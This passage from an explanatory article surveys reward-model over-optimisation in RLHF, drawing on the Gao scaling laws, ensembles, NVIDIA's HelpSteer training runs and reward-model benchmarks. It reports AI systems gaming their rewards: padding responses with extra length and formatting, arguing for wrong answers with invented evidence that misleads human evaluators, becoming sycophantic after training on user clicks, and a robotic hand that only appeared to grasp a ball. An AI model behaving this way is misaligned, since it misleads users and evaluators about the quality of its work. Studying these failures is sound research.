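The evidence for the square root is weaker. A curve based on log M explained almost as much (99.0%), because the two curves have nearly the same shape between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The square root fitted significantly better for the two larger proxies when the labels had no errors. When Aouad and colleagues added random noise that changed 33.6% of the labels, the fit fell to between 94.7% and 96.3%, and log M did about as well.

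The 2022 formulas describe how quality rises and falls as optimisation against one reward model continues. The new law describes only the best point on each curve, so it levels off and never falls. Extra optimisation can still lower quality. Aouad and colleagues used the gold reward to choose the number of samples, which a developer without a gold model can't do.

Aouad and colleagues varied the number of prompts along with the amount of data. Their smallest dataset has 600 comparisons but only two prompts, while the largest has 1,000 prompts, so some of the benefit they attribute to more comparisons may come from the variety of prompts. HelpSteer2 has one pair per prompt, so its size isn't directly comparable. The tests used no human raters or trained policies. Instead of using reinforcement learning, the researchers gave more weight to the high-scoring responses in each sample, which approximates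 the ideal policy.

### Methods without a separate reward model

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but the same pattern appears. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports consistent over-optimisation for DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, with models of 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that performance under such methods commonly rises and then falls as the policy moves away from its starting point. It also introduces a DPO variant that controls the KL penalty differently, and the variant's best result on HH-RLHF was better than DPO's best.

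One possible reason is that the DPO loss compares only the two responses in each pair. Suppose training cuts the preferred response to 14% of its original probability and the rejected one to 0.7%. The ratio between their probabilities has grown 20-fold in favour of the preferred response, so the loss falls even though both have become less likely. The lost probability must go to other responses, possibly ones that nobody has compared. Ordinary DPO never samples from the policy, so nothing corrects the policy if those responses are bad.

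### When a KL penalty can't help

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show that the usefulness of a KL penalty depends on how common very large errors in the reward are. If such errors are extremely rare (light-tailed), as in a normal distribution, the optimal policy can reach any level of quality as the developer relaxes the penalty. If they are more common (heavy-tailed), some policies can get an arbitrarily high reward while being no better than the starting model.

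For example, suppose that one response in a trillion contains a string that the reward model mistakenly gives a reward of 1,000,000. A policy that writes such responses 0.1% of the time raises its average reward by 1,000. Its KL divergence from the original policy is only about 0.02 nats, because the other 99.9% of its responses are unchanged. With a β of 0.05, the penalty is 0.001, so the policy keeps almost all of the added reward even though nearly all its responses are exactly as good as before.

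If rewards follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, a one-in-a-trillion response scores only about 7 above average. A policy that writes it 0.1% of the time raises its average reward by 0.007 and uses about 0.02 nats of KL divergence. With the same 0.02 nats, the policy could gain about 0.2 by slightly favouring better responses to every prompt. In this case, the KL penalty makes broad improvements more worthwhile than rare extremes.

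Kwa and colleagues searched for extreme scores in existing reward models and found results consistent with light-tailed error, so this failure may not be a practical problem for them. They warn that future rewards could have heavy-tailed error, because heavy-tailed quantities are common in real-world applications. Capping the reward would prevent arbitrarily high scores but not ordinary over-optimisation.

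If the proxies in the experiments by Gao and colleagues were like the reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested, they had light tails but were still over-optimised. A mathematical result about ideal policies and well-behaved errors gives little assurance against over-optimisation if the proxy's errors grow as the policy changes.

### KL penalties and early stopping

The KL penalty has been part of RLHF for language models since at least 2019. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes two versions, one with a fixed coefficient β and one that adjusts β during training to keep the KL divergence near a chosen value.

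In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the KL penalty helped no more than stopping training early would have. With a higher β, the policy settled closer to its starting point, but its gold reward matched that of an unpenalised policy at the same KL divergence. The penalty also widened the gap between proxy and gold reward. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

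The developer can't tell from the reward when to stop optimising. Lambert explains in his course on RLHF that the reward model's scores keep rising even on prompts held back for validation. Over-optimisation therefore differs from ordinary overfitting to the training prompts, which held-back prompts would reveal. The developer needs some other measure of quality, such as fresh human ratings or questions with known answers.

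### Ensembles and averaged reward models

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five proxy reward models on the same data, varying only the order of the data and the random starting values of the final layer. They tried three ways of combining the scores: taking the mean, taking the lowest score, and taking the mean minus a multiple of the variance between the scores. The third method penalises responses that the proxies disagree about.

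Suppose that four proxies give response B a poor score and the fifth greatly overrates it, while all five agree about response A:

| Response | Five scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0, 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| B | 6.0, 1.0, 1.5, 1.0, 1.5 | 2.2 | 1.0 | 0.4 |

The mean favours B because of one faulty score, while both of the other rules favour A.

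Coste and colleagues used a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters and a policy with 1.4 billion. In some experiments, they flipped 25% of the labels at random to imitate disagreement between annotators. With best-of-n sampling, they found no over-optimisation for up to 12,500 samples when they used the ensemble's lowest score or penalised its variance. Using the ensemble's mean score did lead to over-optimisation when the labels were noisy. Ensembles raised the final gold reward by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones.

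PPO was harder to control. Without a KL penalty, using the lowest score or penalising variance reduced over-optimisation but didn't eliminate it. Adding a small KL penalty (β = 0.01) prevented it without notable loss of performance. A single reward model needed a β of 0.2, and the policy ended up with a considerably lower gold reward. These results cover 3,000 training steps, so over-optimisation might still appear later.

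Ensembles still helped when the proxies had 1.3 billion parameters, nearly as many as the policy. Four or five proxies were usually enough, but each one must score every response, so the compute needed for scoring rises in proportion to the number of proxies.

An ensemble can only detect an error if its members disagree about it. The random label noise in these experiments favoured ensembles because proxies can respond to it differently. Real annotators share many mistakes, such as accepting a confident false claim, and every proxy trained on their labels may learn them. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) conclude in *Helping or Herding?* that ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it. This is what one would expect if the members share errors.

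In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed an alternative called WARM (weight averaged reward models). It fine-tunes several reward models from the same starting network, then averages their weights into one model, so scoring a response takes no more compute than with a single reward model. For a single linear layer, the averaged model's score is exactly the mean of the separate scores, and for a whole network it may be close to the mean. Averaging should reduce errors that are specific to one model. But the developer can't tell from the averaged model how much the originals disagreed, and so can't use the lowest score or the variance penalty, the two rules that worked best for Coste and colleagues.

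### Fresh labels for the current policy

Another remedy is to collect new human judgements as the policy changes. The 2019 method had an option to collect labels on new samples from the policy and regularly retrain the reward model. If a policy starts writing misspelt pleas for help, labellers will reject them and the next reward model will learn to score them lower.

Stiennon and colleagues also updated their reward model, in large batches. About 12,000 of the roughly 65,000 comparisons used to train the final version included summaries from policies trained with PPO against the previous version. They didn't report how much these comparisons delayed over-optimisation.

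Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit of updating the reward model. They assumed that a and b stay the same after each update and that the distances d add up. Under these assumptions, splitting a total distance d into k equal stages, each with a new reward model, adds b · d · log k to the gold reward. With a = 0.5, b = 0.2 and d = 4.5, one reward model gives a gold reward of 0.90. Four stages would add 0.2 × 4.5 × log 4, or 1.25, more than doubling the gain.

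This prediction is probably too optimistic. Each stage covers a short distance close to the starting point, where the formula is least reliable. The prediction also implies that the gain grows without limit as the developer adds stages. Gao and colleagues note that the result must stop holding at some point, and they didn't run the experiment.

Fresh labels also don't help if labellers judge the wrong thing. In the 2019 work, the policy learned to copy sentences from the text it was meant to summarise. Labellers preferred these summaries, though the researchers thought they were fairly poor. In the 2020 study, Stiennon and colleagues gave labellers detailed instructions and regular feedback. Labellers then agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with each other.

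### A gold model is not a person

Most of these experiments measure how far a small reward model departs from a larger one. If both overrate long answers, a policy that pads its responses will score higher on both, and the padding will look like an improvement. Gao and colleagues, whose gold and proxy models all used the GPT-3 architecture, acknowledge that reward models' scores may be substantially correlated. An earlier model in the same series as the 2026 study's gold model did slightly worse than chance on RM-Bench's hard comparisons. If the gold model has a similar weakness, the study could miss over-optimisation that takes the form of elaborate wrong answers.

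The gold model can also score a heavily optimised policy too low. Such a policy may write text unlike anything in the gold model's training data, and the gold model's low scores for that text may be as unreliable as the proxy's high ones.

A high gold reward doesn't guarantee correctness either. In the riddle about holes and water, the gold model scored the pothole answer 0.55 and the sponge answer, which is the usual one, 0.48. Sampling 30,000 responses instead of 10 improved the answer as measured by gold reward.

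Gao and colleagues describe a further gap between what labellers choose and what people want. In an earlier OpenAI experiment, a robotic hand trained on human feedback learned to look as if it was grasping a ball when it wasn't. A gold model that stands in for the labellers would give the trick a high score, since the labellers approved of it. Gao and colleagues also warn that their formulas may fail for more capable models that deliberately manipulate a reward model, which the models they tested were too weak to do.

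The best reason to trust the general shape of the curves is that Stiennon and colleagues found the same shape using human labellers. But their labellers judged short summaries written by 2020 models, so we can't infer from their results where quality would peak for a modern chat assistant.

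## What happened when chat models were trained on these rewards?

In 2024 and 2025, NVIDIA trained several chat models using its HelpSteer reward models. LLM judges gave the trained models higher scores, in two cases by a wide margin, but scores on tests with known answers either hardly changed or fell. One model's responses also became more than three times as long. In a separate experiment, RLHF raised human evaluators' approval of responses but did not make the responses more correct, although later reviewers found serious faults in the setup.

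### HelpSteer2: a small gain and a lower TruthfulQA score

For HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3 70B on 100,000 conversations, mostly written by other language models. They then ran PPO on the HelpSteer2 prompts for 64 steps, with a KL coefficient β of only 0.003. The reward combined the predicted ratings for helpfulness, correctness and coherence. They also trained a separate policy with DPO, using the more helpful response in each HelpSteer2 pair as the preferred one.

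| Model | MT-Bench | Arena Hard | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned starting model | 7.96 | 39.6 | 32.9 | 0.6025 |
| After PPO | 8.13 | 39.9 | 33.2 | 0.5629 |
| After DPO | 8.04 | 41.8 | 30.7 | 0.6321 |

PPO raised the MT-Bench score by 0.17 points out of 10. Wang and colleagues evaluated the policy every four steps and chose which version to keep by its MT-Bench score, so some of this gain may be luck. On Arena Hard and AlpacaEval, the gain was 0.3 points, well within the margin of error. The choice of fine-tuning data mattered much more. When they fine-tuned the base model on Open Assistant's conversations instead, it scored only 6.75 on MT-Bench.

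The drop in TruthfulQA is harder to dismiss. Wang and colleagues suspect that the policy got worse at multiple-choice questions during training because HelpSteer2 has too few of them. They add that earlier research found a similar drop with PPO.

A lack of multiple-choice questions can't be the whole explanation, because DPO used the same dataset and raised the TruthfulQA score. Wang and colleagues attribute that rise to the close correlation between HelpSteer2's helpfulness and correctness ratings, which means the preferred response is usually also the more accurate one. But the score fell with PPO, even though its reward gave predicted correctness the largest weight. One difference is that DPO learned from responses that people had rated, while the PPO policy generated new responses that the reward model rated. The policy may have learned to make claims that the reward model wrongly rated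 as correct.

The format of the test may also have played a part. This version of TruthfulQA lists true and false answers to each question and measures how much of the model's probability goes to the true ones, without having the model write an answer. PPO directly adjusts only the probabilities of responses that the policy writes during training, but the probabilities of the test's answers can shift as a side effect. The policy could therefore score lower without telling users more falsehoods. Researchers would have to check its written answers to the same questions to find out.

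### HelpSteer2-Preference: a much larger gain

Later in 2024, Wang and colleagues started from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, which Meta had already trained as a chat assistant. They used their best reward model, which scored 94.1% on RewardBench, to compare several training algorithms. With REINFORCE, the chat model generated four responses to each of 64 prompts per step. They kept the version from step 95, after it had generated about 24,000 responses. The run used the equivalent of about 500 hours on one H100 chip, which is little compute by industry standards.

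| Model | MT-Bench | Arena Hard | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 8.22 | 55.7 | 38.1 | 1,729 |
| After DPO with the scaled loss | 8.74 | 52.9 | 41.0 | 1,515 |
| After PPO | 8.74 | 58.6 | 43.8 | 1,843 |
| After REINFORCE | 8.98 | 85.0 | 57.6 | 2,200 |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 version | 8.74 | 79.3 | 57.5 | 1,752 |

With the same reward model, training with REINFORCE raised the chat model's Arena Hard score by 29.3 points, while PPO raised it by only 2.9. Wang and colleagues found that REINFORCE also raised the reward itself much more. They suggest that PPO's extra network, which estimates the expected reward, made training biased and unstable. REINFORCE also sampled four times as many responses per step, so the choice of algorithm may not explain the whole difference.

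The policy with the highest reward got the best scores from the judge and wrote the longest responses. The reward model may have rewarded real quality, or it and the judge may both give high scores to the same superficial features.

Tests with checkable answers give some idea of whether the policy became more capable:

| Test | Before | After REINFORCE |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 82.2% | 82.4% |
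| GSM8K (school maths) | 91.6% | 90.9% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 80.5% | 83.5% |

Wang and colleagues conclude from these results that training didn't make the model forget what it knew. The results also show little evidence that it learned much. HumanEval has 164 problems, so the gain of 3 percentage points means the model solved only five more. Yet its score on Arena Hard, where more than half the prompts involve coding, rose by 29.3 points.

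The two results can both be right because HumanEval asks for short functions, while a response to an Arena Hard prompt can also improve by explaining the code or covering more of the request. Wang and colleagues also ran all three tests without asking the model to reason step by step, which may have hidden an improvement in how it works through problems. When they asked "How many r in strawberry?", the REINFORCE policy listed the ten letters one by one and correctly counted three. The starting model, GPT-4o and the policies trained with DPO and PPO all answered two. The longer answer was better because it included the working, but one popular puzzle is weak evidence of a general improvement.

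### How AlpacaEval corrects for length

AlpacaEval has 805 mostly simple instructions. For each one, a GPT-4-Turbo judge compares the tested model's response with one from GPT-4-Turbo and gives the probability that the tested model's response is better. The ordinary win rate is the average of these probabilities.

AlpacaEval calculates the length-controlled win rate by fitting a logistic regression to the judge's preferences. The regression predicts each preference from the two models being compared, the difference in length between their responses and the difficulty of the instruction. AlpacaEval then sets the length difference to zero and recalculates the win rate, which estimates how often the judge would prefer the model if its responses were as long as GPT-4-Turbo's.

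Suppose that, for one instruction, the tested model's strength contributes 0.2 to the prediction, its longer response contributes 0.6 and difficulty contributes nothing. The predicted chance of winning is 1 / (1 + exp(−0.8)), or 69%. Without the length term, the chance is 1 / (1 + exp(−0.2)), or 55%.

The REINFORCE policy's length-controlled win rate rose from 38.1% to 57.6%, which Wang and colleagues take as a sign that the extra text is meaningful. The result makes it unlikely that length alone explains the gain. But the length correction doesn't remove the effects of headings, bold type or a confident tone, which can all change along with length. Like other length corrections, it can remove some real quality from the score. The Arena Hard score, which rose the most, has no length correction.

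### Why a judge can share the reward model's biases

NVIDIA's reward model and OpenAI's GPT-4, the judge, were both trained on human feedback, so both can learn to give higher scores to responses that look thorough and well organised. GPT-4's score can then rise for the same superficial reasons as the reward, just as a gold reward model can share a proxy's errors.

Agreement between the judge and the reward model would be more convincing if they had different weaknesses. Human voters are one alternative to the judge, though they can have the same biases. NVIDIA released the REINFORCE policy as Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Instruct and reported its position on Chatbot Arena on 24 October 2024. It ranked 9th on the ordinary leaderboard and 26th after the correction for length and formatting.

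The model was clearly popular with people as well as with GPT-4-Turbo, but much of its lead over similar models was associated with the style of its responses. The drop of 17 places may exaggerate this, because many models on the leaderboard had nearly equal scores and the correction for style also removes any benefit readers got from clearer formatting.

### HelpSteer3-Preference: a collapsed training run

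For HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues again used REINFORCE, this time starting from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, with the reward model trained on the English data. They first tried a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, the same as the year before, but the policy collapsed around step 140. They say this is why they lowered the rate to 2 × 10⁻⁷, but they don't describe the collapse. They reported no collapse at the lower rate and kept the version from step 430.

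Policies trained on two other reward models did not collapse at the higher rate, but their runs were too short to show whether the English reward model caused the collapse. Each run made at most one pass through its prompts, with 64 prompts per step. That is about 120 steps for the multilingual data and no more than 135 for HelpSteer2-Preference, so neither could reach step 140.

The collapse also isn't clear evidence of over-optimisation, because a high learning rate can make training unstable whatever the reward. Multiplying the learning rate by the number of steps gives a rough upper limit on how far the weights can move. The first run collapsed after 140 steps at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, which gives a limit of 700 × 10⁻⁷. The version that was kept trained for 430 steps at 2 × 10⁻⁷, which gives a higher limit of 860 × 10⁻⁷. This suggests that the collapse came from the size of each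 step rather than the total amount of training. The comparison is rough because updates in different directions partly cancel out.

### HelpSteer3-Preference: much longer responses

At the lower learning rate, the policy's Arena Hard score rose from 62.4 to 87.0 and its MT-Bench score from 8.29 to 9.24. On WildBench, a set of 1,024 varied requests from real users, it rose from 52.5 to 60.0. Wang and colleagues also measured how the style of the responses changed:

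| Average per response | MT-Bench | Arena Hard | WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characters | 1,828 → 6,920 | 3,020 → 10,203 | 3,790 → 13,133 |
| Headings | 0.7 → 6.6 | 0.6 → 9.0 | 0.6 → 9.7 |
| Bold markers | 3.2 → 15.4 | 5.5 → 20.1 | 5.7 → 25.3 |
| List items | 5.1 → 16.5 | 10.2 → 23.7 | 11.0 → 29.0 |

The responses contain more bold type and lists mostly because they are longer. On Arena Hard, bold markers per 1,000 characters rose only from 1.8 to 2.0 and list items fell from 3.4 to 2.3, but headings rose from 0.2 to 0.9.

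Training greatly magnified the annotators' preference for length. In the English parts of the data, preferred responses were only 9% to 19% longer than rejected ones, but the policy's responses became 3.4 to 3.8 times as long as before. Responses in the English data averaged about 1,700 to 2,100 characters, so the reward model was scoring text several times longer than most of its training data. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the policy exploited the reward model's bias toward length.

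Wang and colleagues capped WildBench responses at 4,096 tokens, or about 16,000 characters of ordinary English. The policy's responses averaged more than 13,000 characters, so many probably reached the cap before they were finished. Without the cap, the policy might have written even more.

Some of the improvement didn't depend on length. The policy trained on the multilingual reward model gained 7.4 points on Arena Hard while writing slightly shorter responses than the starting model. The policy trained on the English reward model gained 24.6. The 17.2-point difference isn't all due to length bias, because the two reward models differed in what else they had learned.

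### A folk tune with a lesson attached

An example in the HelpSteer3-Preference paper shows what the extra text can contain. The user asks for a folk melody in ABC notation, which represents music with letters and numbers. The policy trained on the multilingual reward model writes a tune and a short explanation. The policy trained on the English one writes an introduction to the notation, a tune, a commentary on the tune, a list of software and five tips for composing folk music.

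Wang and colleagues argue that such a response is most useful to beginners, who can skip what they don't need. They suggest that many annotators for general chat were beginners in niche subjects, since nobody had selected them for specialist knowledge.

But beginners are also the least likely to notice mistakes in the lesson. The lesson describes the final note, A4, as a whole note, but the tune's default length is an eighth note, so A4 lasts four eighths, or a half note. It also describes an apostrophe as raising a note by a semitone, when in ABC notation it raises the note by an octave.

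The user hadn't asked for any of this instruction. Each additional section gives the policy another chance to make a mistake, and an annotator who doesn't know the notation might still rate the response as more complete. One example can't show how often the longer responses contain errors. To measure that, experts would have to check the claims in a random sample of responses from before and after training.

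### When approval rises and correctness doesn't

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured human approval and correctness separately on two tasks with known answers. In the reading task, the policy chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a program, which counted as correct only if it passed every test for the problem. Each problem had 34 tests on average.

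Wen and colleagues used PPO to train models with 7 billion parameters. For the reading task, they tried one reward model trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and another trained on Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, the policy got a reward if its program passed the two easiest tests. They chose this rule because evaluators in a pilot study had checked programs with only a few simple tests.

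The evaluators were 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience. They had three minutes to judge each reading answer and ten minutes for each program, and they earned more for correct judgements. They didn't know whether a response came from the model before or after RLHF.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
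| Reading, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | Up 18.3 points |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, so the increase isn't due to a different mix of questions. With the task-specific reward, the evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time about a question with two possible answers, which is worse than guessing.

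Wen and colleagues also found that, in the reading task, the policy learned to support wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. Its programs became harder to read and contained fewer of the common errors that people look for, and some incorrect programs passed all the tests that the evaluators wrote. This doesn't require an intention to deceive, because training reinforces whatever earns a reward, and a convincing wrong answer can earn the same reward as a correct one.

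Chandna, Fluri and Carroll challenged this result in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They reviewed the experiment's code and reported major bugs. They argue that the bugs made the training unrealistic and especially easy to exploit, and may explain much of the result. When they corrected the problems in one of the three settings, they found no evidence for the original claim. They don't dispute that training on human feedback can reward misleading answers.

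The experiment shows that people can approve of more wrong answers after a model is trained on a flawed reward, but it is poor evidence of how often this happens in ordinary RLHF. Chandna and colleagues retested only one setting, so the others remain unresolved. The programming reward also built in a gap between approval and correctness by ignoring nearly all of the tests that determined whether a program was correct.

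Detecting such errors from inside the model may be difficult. Wen and colleagues tried a probe, a simple classifier that takes a network's internal activity as input. It had almost perfectly identified a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did no better than chance on these policies. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) interprets a failure of this kind as showing only that a probe trained on one task doesn't transfer to another. The network may still contain a signal that a different probe could find.

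The same study applies the distinction between approval and correctness to invented references. An answer with citations looks well sourced even if the references are invented, and readers can't tell without checking them. Checking is slow, and pipelines for collecting preferences usually skip it.

### GPT-4o and users' clicks

The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 is a case of optimising for approval in a widely used product. OpenAI said the new rewards, including users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, had together weakened its main reward signal, which had previously limited sycophancy. Its pre-launch checks did not include a specific test for sycophancy. The company said it would in future block a launch over sycophancy even if user tests looked good.

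The case shows that adding a measure of approval can make an assistant worse, even when it comes from real users. Collecting more clicks would not have corrected this, because clicks record whether users liked a response, not whether it was good advice.

It can't show that HelpSteer rewards produce sycophancy, because HelpSteer's annotators follow written instructions and mostly judge answers to other people's questions. But none of the benchmarks NVIDIA reported for its HelpSteer policies was designed to measure sycophancy, so the policies' high scores don't rule it out.

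### Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena

The same month, Meta released its Llama 4 models and advertised a second-place Chatbot Arena score of 1417 for one of them, Maverick. The score belonged to an experimental chat version that differed from the one released for download. Chatbot Arena's operators said Meta should have made clearer that it had customised this version to appeal to human voters. They published more than 2,000 of its comparisons, in which many of its responses were long, chatty and full of emojis. When they tested the downloadable version, it ranked about 32nd.

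The two versions belonged to the same model family, so the gap suggests that tuning a model's conversational style can greatly affect how people vote. The gap doesn't show that the experimental version was less accurate, because votes don't record whether an answer was correct. Meta didn't explain in detail how it trained that version, so we can't tell whether a reward model was responsible or whether further training had started to make the responses worse.

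Lack of disclosure was part of the problem, but not for NVIDIA's 2024 model, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Instruct. NVIDIA published the model's weights, along with the reward model used to train it and the preference data used to train that reward model. Other researchers can therefore rerun the tests with different judges or check the facts in the model's responses.

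## Do reward-model test scores predict the quality of the trained assistant?

Test scores only partly predict the quality of the trained assistant. A reward model's score on a test of response pairs is a good guide to how well it will pick the best of several responses, but a much poorer guide to how good an assistant will become when developers train it against that reward model. In one set of experiments from 2025, the three reward models with the highest test scores produced some of the worst-performing trained models.

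### Fixed pairs and a changing policy

The designers of a pair test choose its responses in advance and use the same ones for every reward model. But training pushes the assistant toward responses that the reward model overrates, including kinds that no test contains.

A reward model's rare errors can matter a great deal when it is used to search for high-scoring responses. Suppose one response in 100 contains an invented quotation, and the reward model scores these responses above all others but otherwise ranks correctly. Only about 2% of random pairs include such a response, so the reward model would still get at least 98% on a pair test. But if a developer draws 100 responses and keeps the highest-scoring one, there is a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) that at least one contains an invented quotation and that such a response is therefore kept. Reinforcement learning would also make invented quotations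 more common.

Test scores can also understate how well a reward model will work in training. A reward model may lose points for misjudging kinds of response that the policy never produces, and these errors do no harm in training.

### Why NVIDIA stopped using RewardBench

*RewardBench* (2024) introduced the first widely used test of reward models, when developers documented their chat models in detail but published little about the reward models used to train them. Its tasks fall into four categories. Chat pairs a good response with a bad one, and Chat-Hard pairs a great response with a merely good one. Safety pairs refusals with compliance, and Reasoning pairs correct and incorrect answers in maths and code. The overall score is the average across the four categories.

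NVIDIA used RewardBench throughout its HelpSteer2 work but dropped it for HelpSteer3-Preference. By then, the best reward models scored above 95%, and Wang and colleagues worried that any further gains might come from overfitting to the test. They also objected to the maths tasks, where the format of the final answer reveals which response is correct. Maths counts for half of the Reasoning category, so a reward model could get up to an eighth of the overall score just by recognising the format.

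Their other objection was to labels from GPT-4. In 2024, NVIDIA's best reward model narrowly beat Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B overall, by 94.1% to 93.8%, but lost in Chat-Hard by 85.7% to 91.4%. Wang and colleagues split Chat-Hard by the source of its labels:

| Chat-Hard subset | Source of labels | NVIDIA | Skywork | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar manual | People | 76.1% | 78.3% | 2.2 |
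| LLMBar neighbor | People | 88.8% | 89.6% | 0.8 |
| LLMBar natural | People | 95.0% | 96.0% | 1.0 |
| LLMBar GPTInst | GPT-4 | 87.0% | 97.8% | 10.8 |
| LLMBar GPTOut | GPT-4 | 72.3% | 91.5% | 19.2 |
| MT-Bench hard | GPT-4 | 75.7% | 86.5% | 10.8 |

These percentages are consistent with subsets of 37 to 134 tasks. If those sizes are right, Skywork's reward model passed 26 more tasks than NVIDIA's, and 23 of those 26 had GPT-4 labels. Skywork's training data included a dataset that GPT-4 had judged, so its reward model may have learned GPT-4's preferences.

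NVIDIA had an interest in this explanation because its model had scored lower, but the LLMBar and MT-Bench papers had already noted that these tasks favour models trained on GPT-4 data. The subsets also differ in how the wrong responses were produced, so Skywork's data may have covered those kinds of mistake better. The comparison can't distinguish between the two explanations.

### Three HelpSteer3 policies

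NVIDIA tested its HelpSteer3-Preference reward models on RM-Bench, which checks whether a model favours correctness over style, and JudgeBench, which pairs right and wrong answers in general knowledge, logical reasoning, maths and coding. JudgeBench's creators designed it for LLM judges, but it can also test reward models. The best reward model in the original JudgeBench results scored only 64.3%, while guessing would score 50%.

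Wang and colleagues then trained Llama 3.3 70B Instruct against three reward models: the English and multilingual models from HelpSteer3-Preference, and the 2024 model trained on HelpSteer2 data. The table shows each reward model's test scores and the results of the policy trained against it.

| Reward model | RM-Bench | RM-Bench easy | RM-Bench hard | JudgeBench | Arena Hard | MT-Bench | WildBench |
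|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 79.9% | 92.1% | 71.1% | 73.7% | 87.0 | 9.24 | 60.0 |
| Multilingual | 82.4% | 86.5% | 80.0% | 69.4% | 69.8 | 8.81 | 55.5 |
| 2024 model | 70.7% | 92.2% | 48.0% | 66.9% | 80.7 | 9.04 | 58.9 |
| None (starting policy) | – | – | – | – | 62.4 | 8.29 | 52.5 |

The multilingual reward model has the best RM-Bench score, but the policy trained with it ranked last of the three on every benchmark. The 2024 model has the worst overall score on both reward-model tests, but its policy ranked second on each benchmark.

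The English model scores highest on JudgeBench, but the other two rank in the opposite order to their trained policies' Arena Hard scores. The published JudgeBench scores are consistent with a test of 350 pairs, which gives a standard error of about 2.4 points, so the 2.5-point gap between the multilingual and 2024 models could easily be chance. The 10.9-point gap between their policies on Arena Hard is well outside the reported margins of about 2 points.

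The multilingual model scores clearly last only on RM-Bench's easy comparisons, where the correct answer is the more elaborate one. This would make sense if the judges of the finished policies also preferred elaborate answers. But a test has a one-in-six chance of ranking three policies correctly by luck, so no column in this table could be strong evidence either way.

The comparison also has several confounds. Wang and colleagues trained each policy on the prompts from its own reward model's training set, so the prompts changed along with the reward. The policies they kept had trained for 90 to 430 steps. The English policy trained for longer than the multilingual one and, even with its lower learning rate, could have moved over 40% further from its starting point, which may partly explain its higher score.

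The benchmarks were essentially in English, which put the multilingual policy at a disadvantage. It was trained on prompts in 13 other languages, and the benchmarks didn't measure whether it had improved in those languages. The judges may also have rewarded style, since the English policy's responses had become more than three times as long.

RM-Bench scores better predicted how the policies would write. The multilingual reward model was the least sensitive to length, and the policy trained with it gave responses about as long as before. If elaborate answers are a fault, the reward model that scored higher on RM-Bench may have been the better one after all.

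### Nine policies and 12,190 votes

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) tested the link between reward-model scores and human votes more directly in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*. They built a two-part test called Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE). One part contains 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena. The other contains 2,555 prompts with checkable answers and 32 responses to each, all from the same language model. The wrong responses are therefore a model's own mistakes, not errors that someone inserted.

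To find out which test scores predict the quality of the trained assistant, the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with DPO nine times, using a different reward model each time. They generated 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. For each prompt, they used the response the reward model scored highest as the preferred one and a randomly chosen one of the 16 as the rejected one. They then put the nine trained models on Chatbot Arena for six days in September 2024 and collected 12,190 votes without revealing which model was which.

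| Reward model | Arena score of its policy | Accuracy on PPE's checkable answers |
|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 1216 | 69% |
| Athene-RM-8B | 1209 | 62% |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 1204 | 60% |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 1200 | 64% |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 1189 | 61% |
| None (starting policy) | 1178 | – |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 1176 | 61% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 1173 | 56% |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 1173 | 63% |
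| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 1172 | 61% |

The best policy scored 38 points above the starting policy on Arena's scale, which means that voters would prefer it about 55% of the time. Four of the nine reward models produced no improvement, including NVIDIA's Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, which was trained on HelpSteer2. The policy trained with it scored too close to the starting policy to show that training did any harm. On PPE's programming problems, the same reward model chose working code over broken code only 49% of the time, no better than guessing.

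RewardBench was no help in choosing between these reward models, because its scores correlated negatively with the Arena scores of the policies trained with them. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B scored 93.8% on RewardBench but produced one of the lowest-scoring policies. However, Frick and colleagues had deliberately picked popular reward models with high RewardBench scores. Even a useful test can fail to predict which candidate is best when they all score almost the same on it, so RewardBench may still be able to separate good reward models from bad ones.

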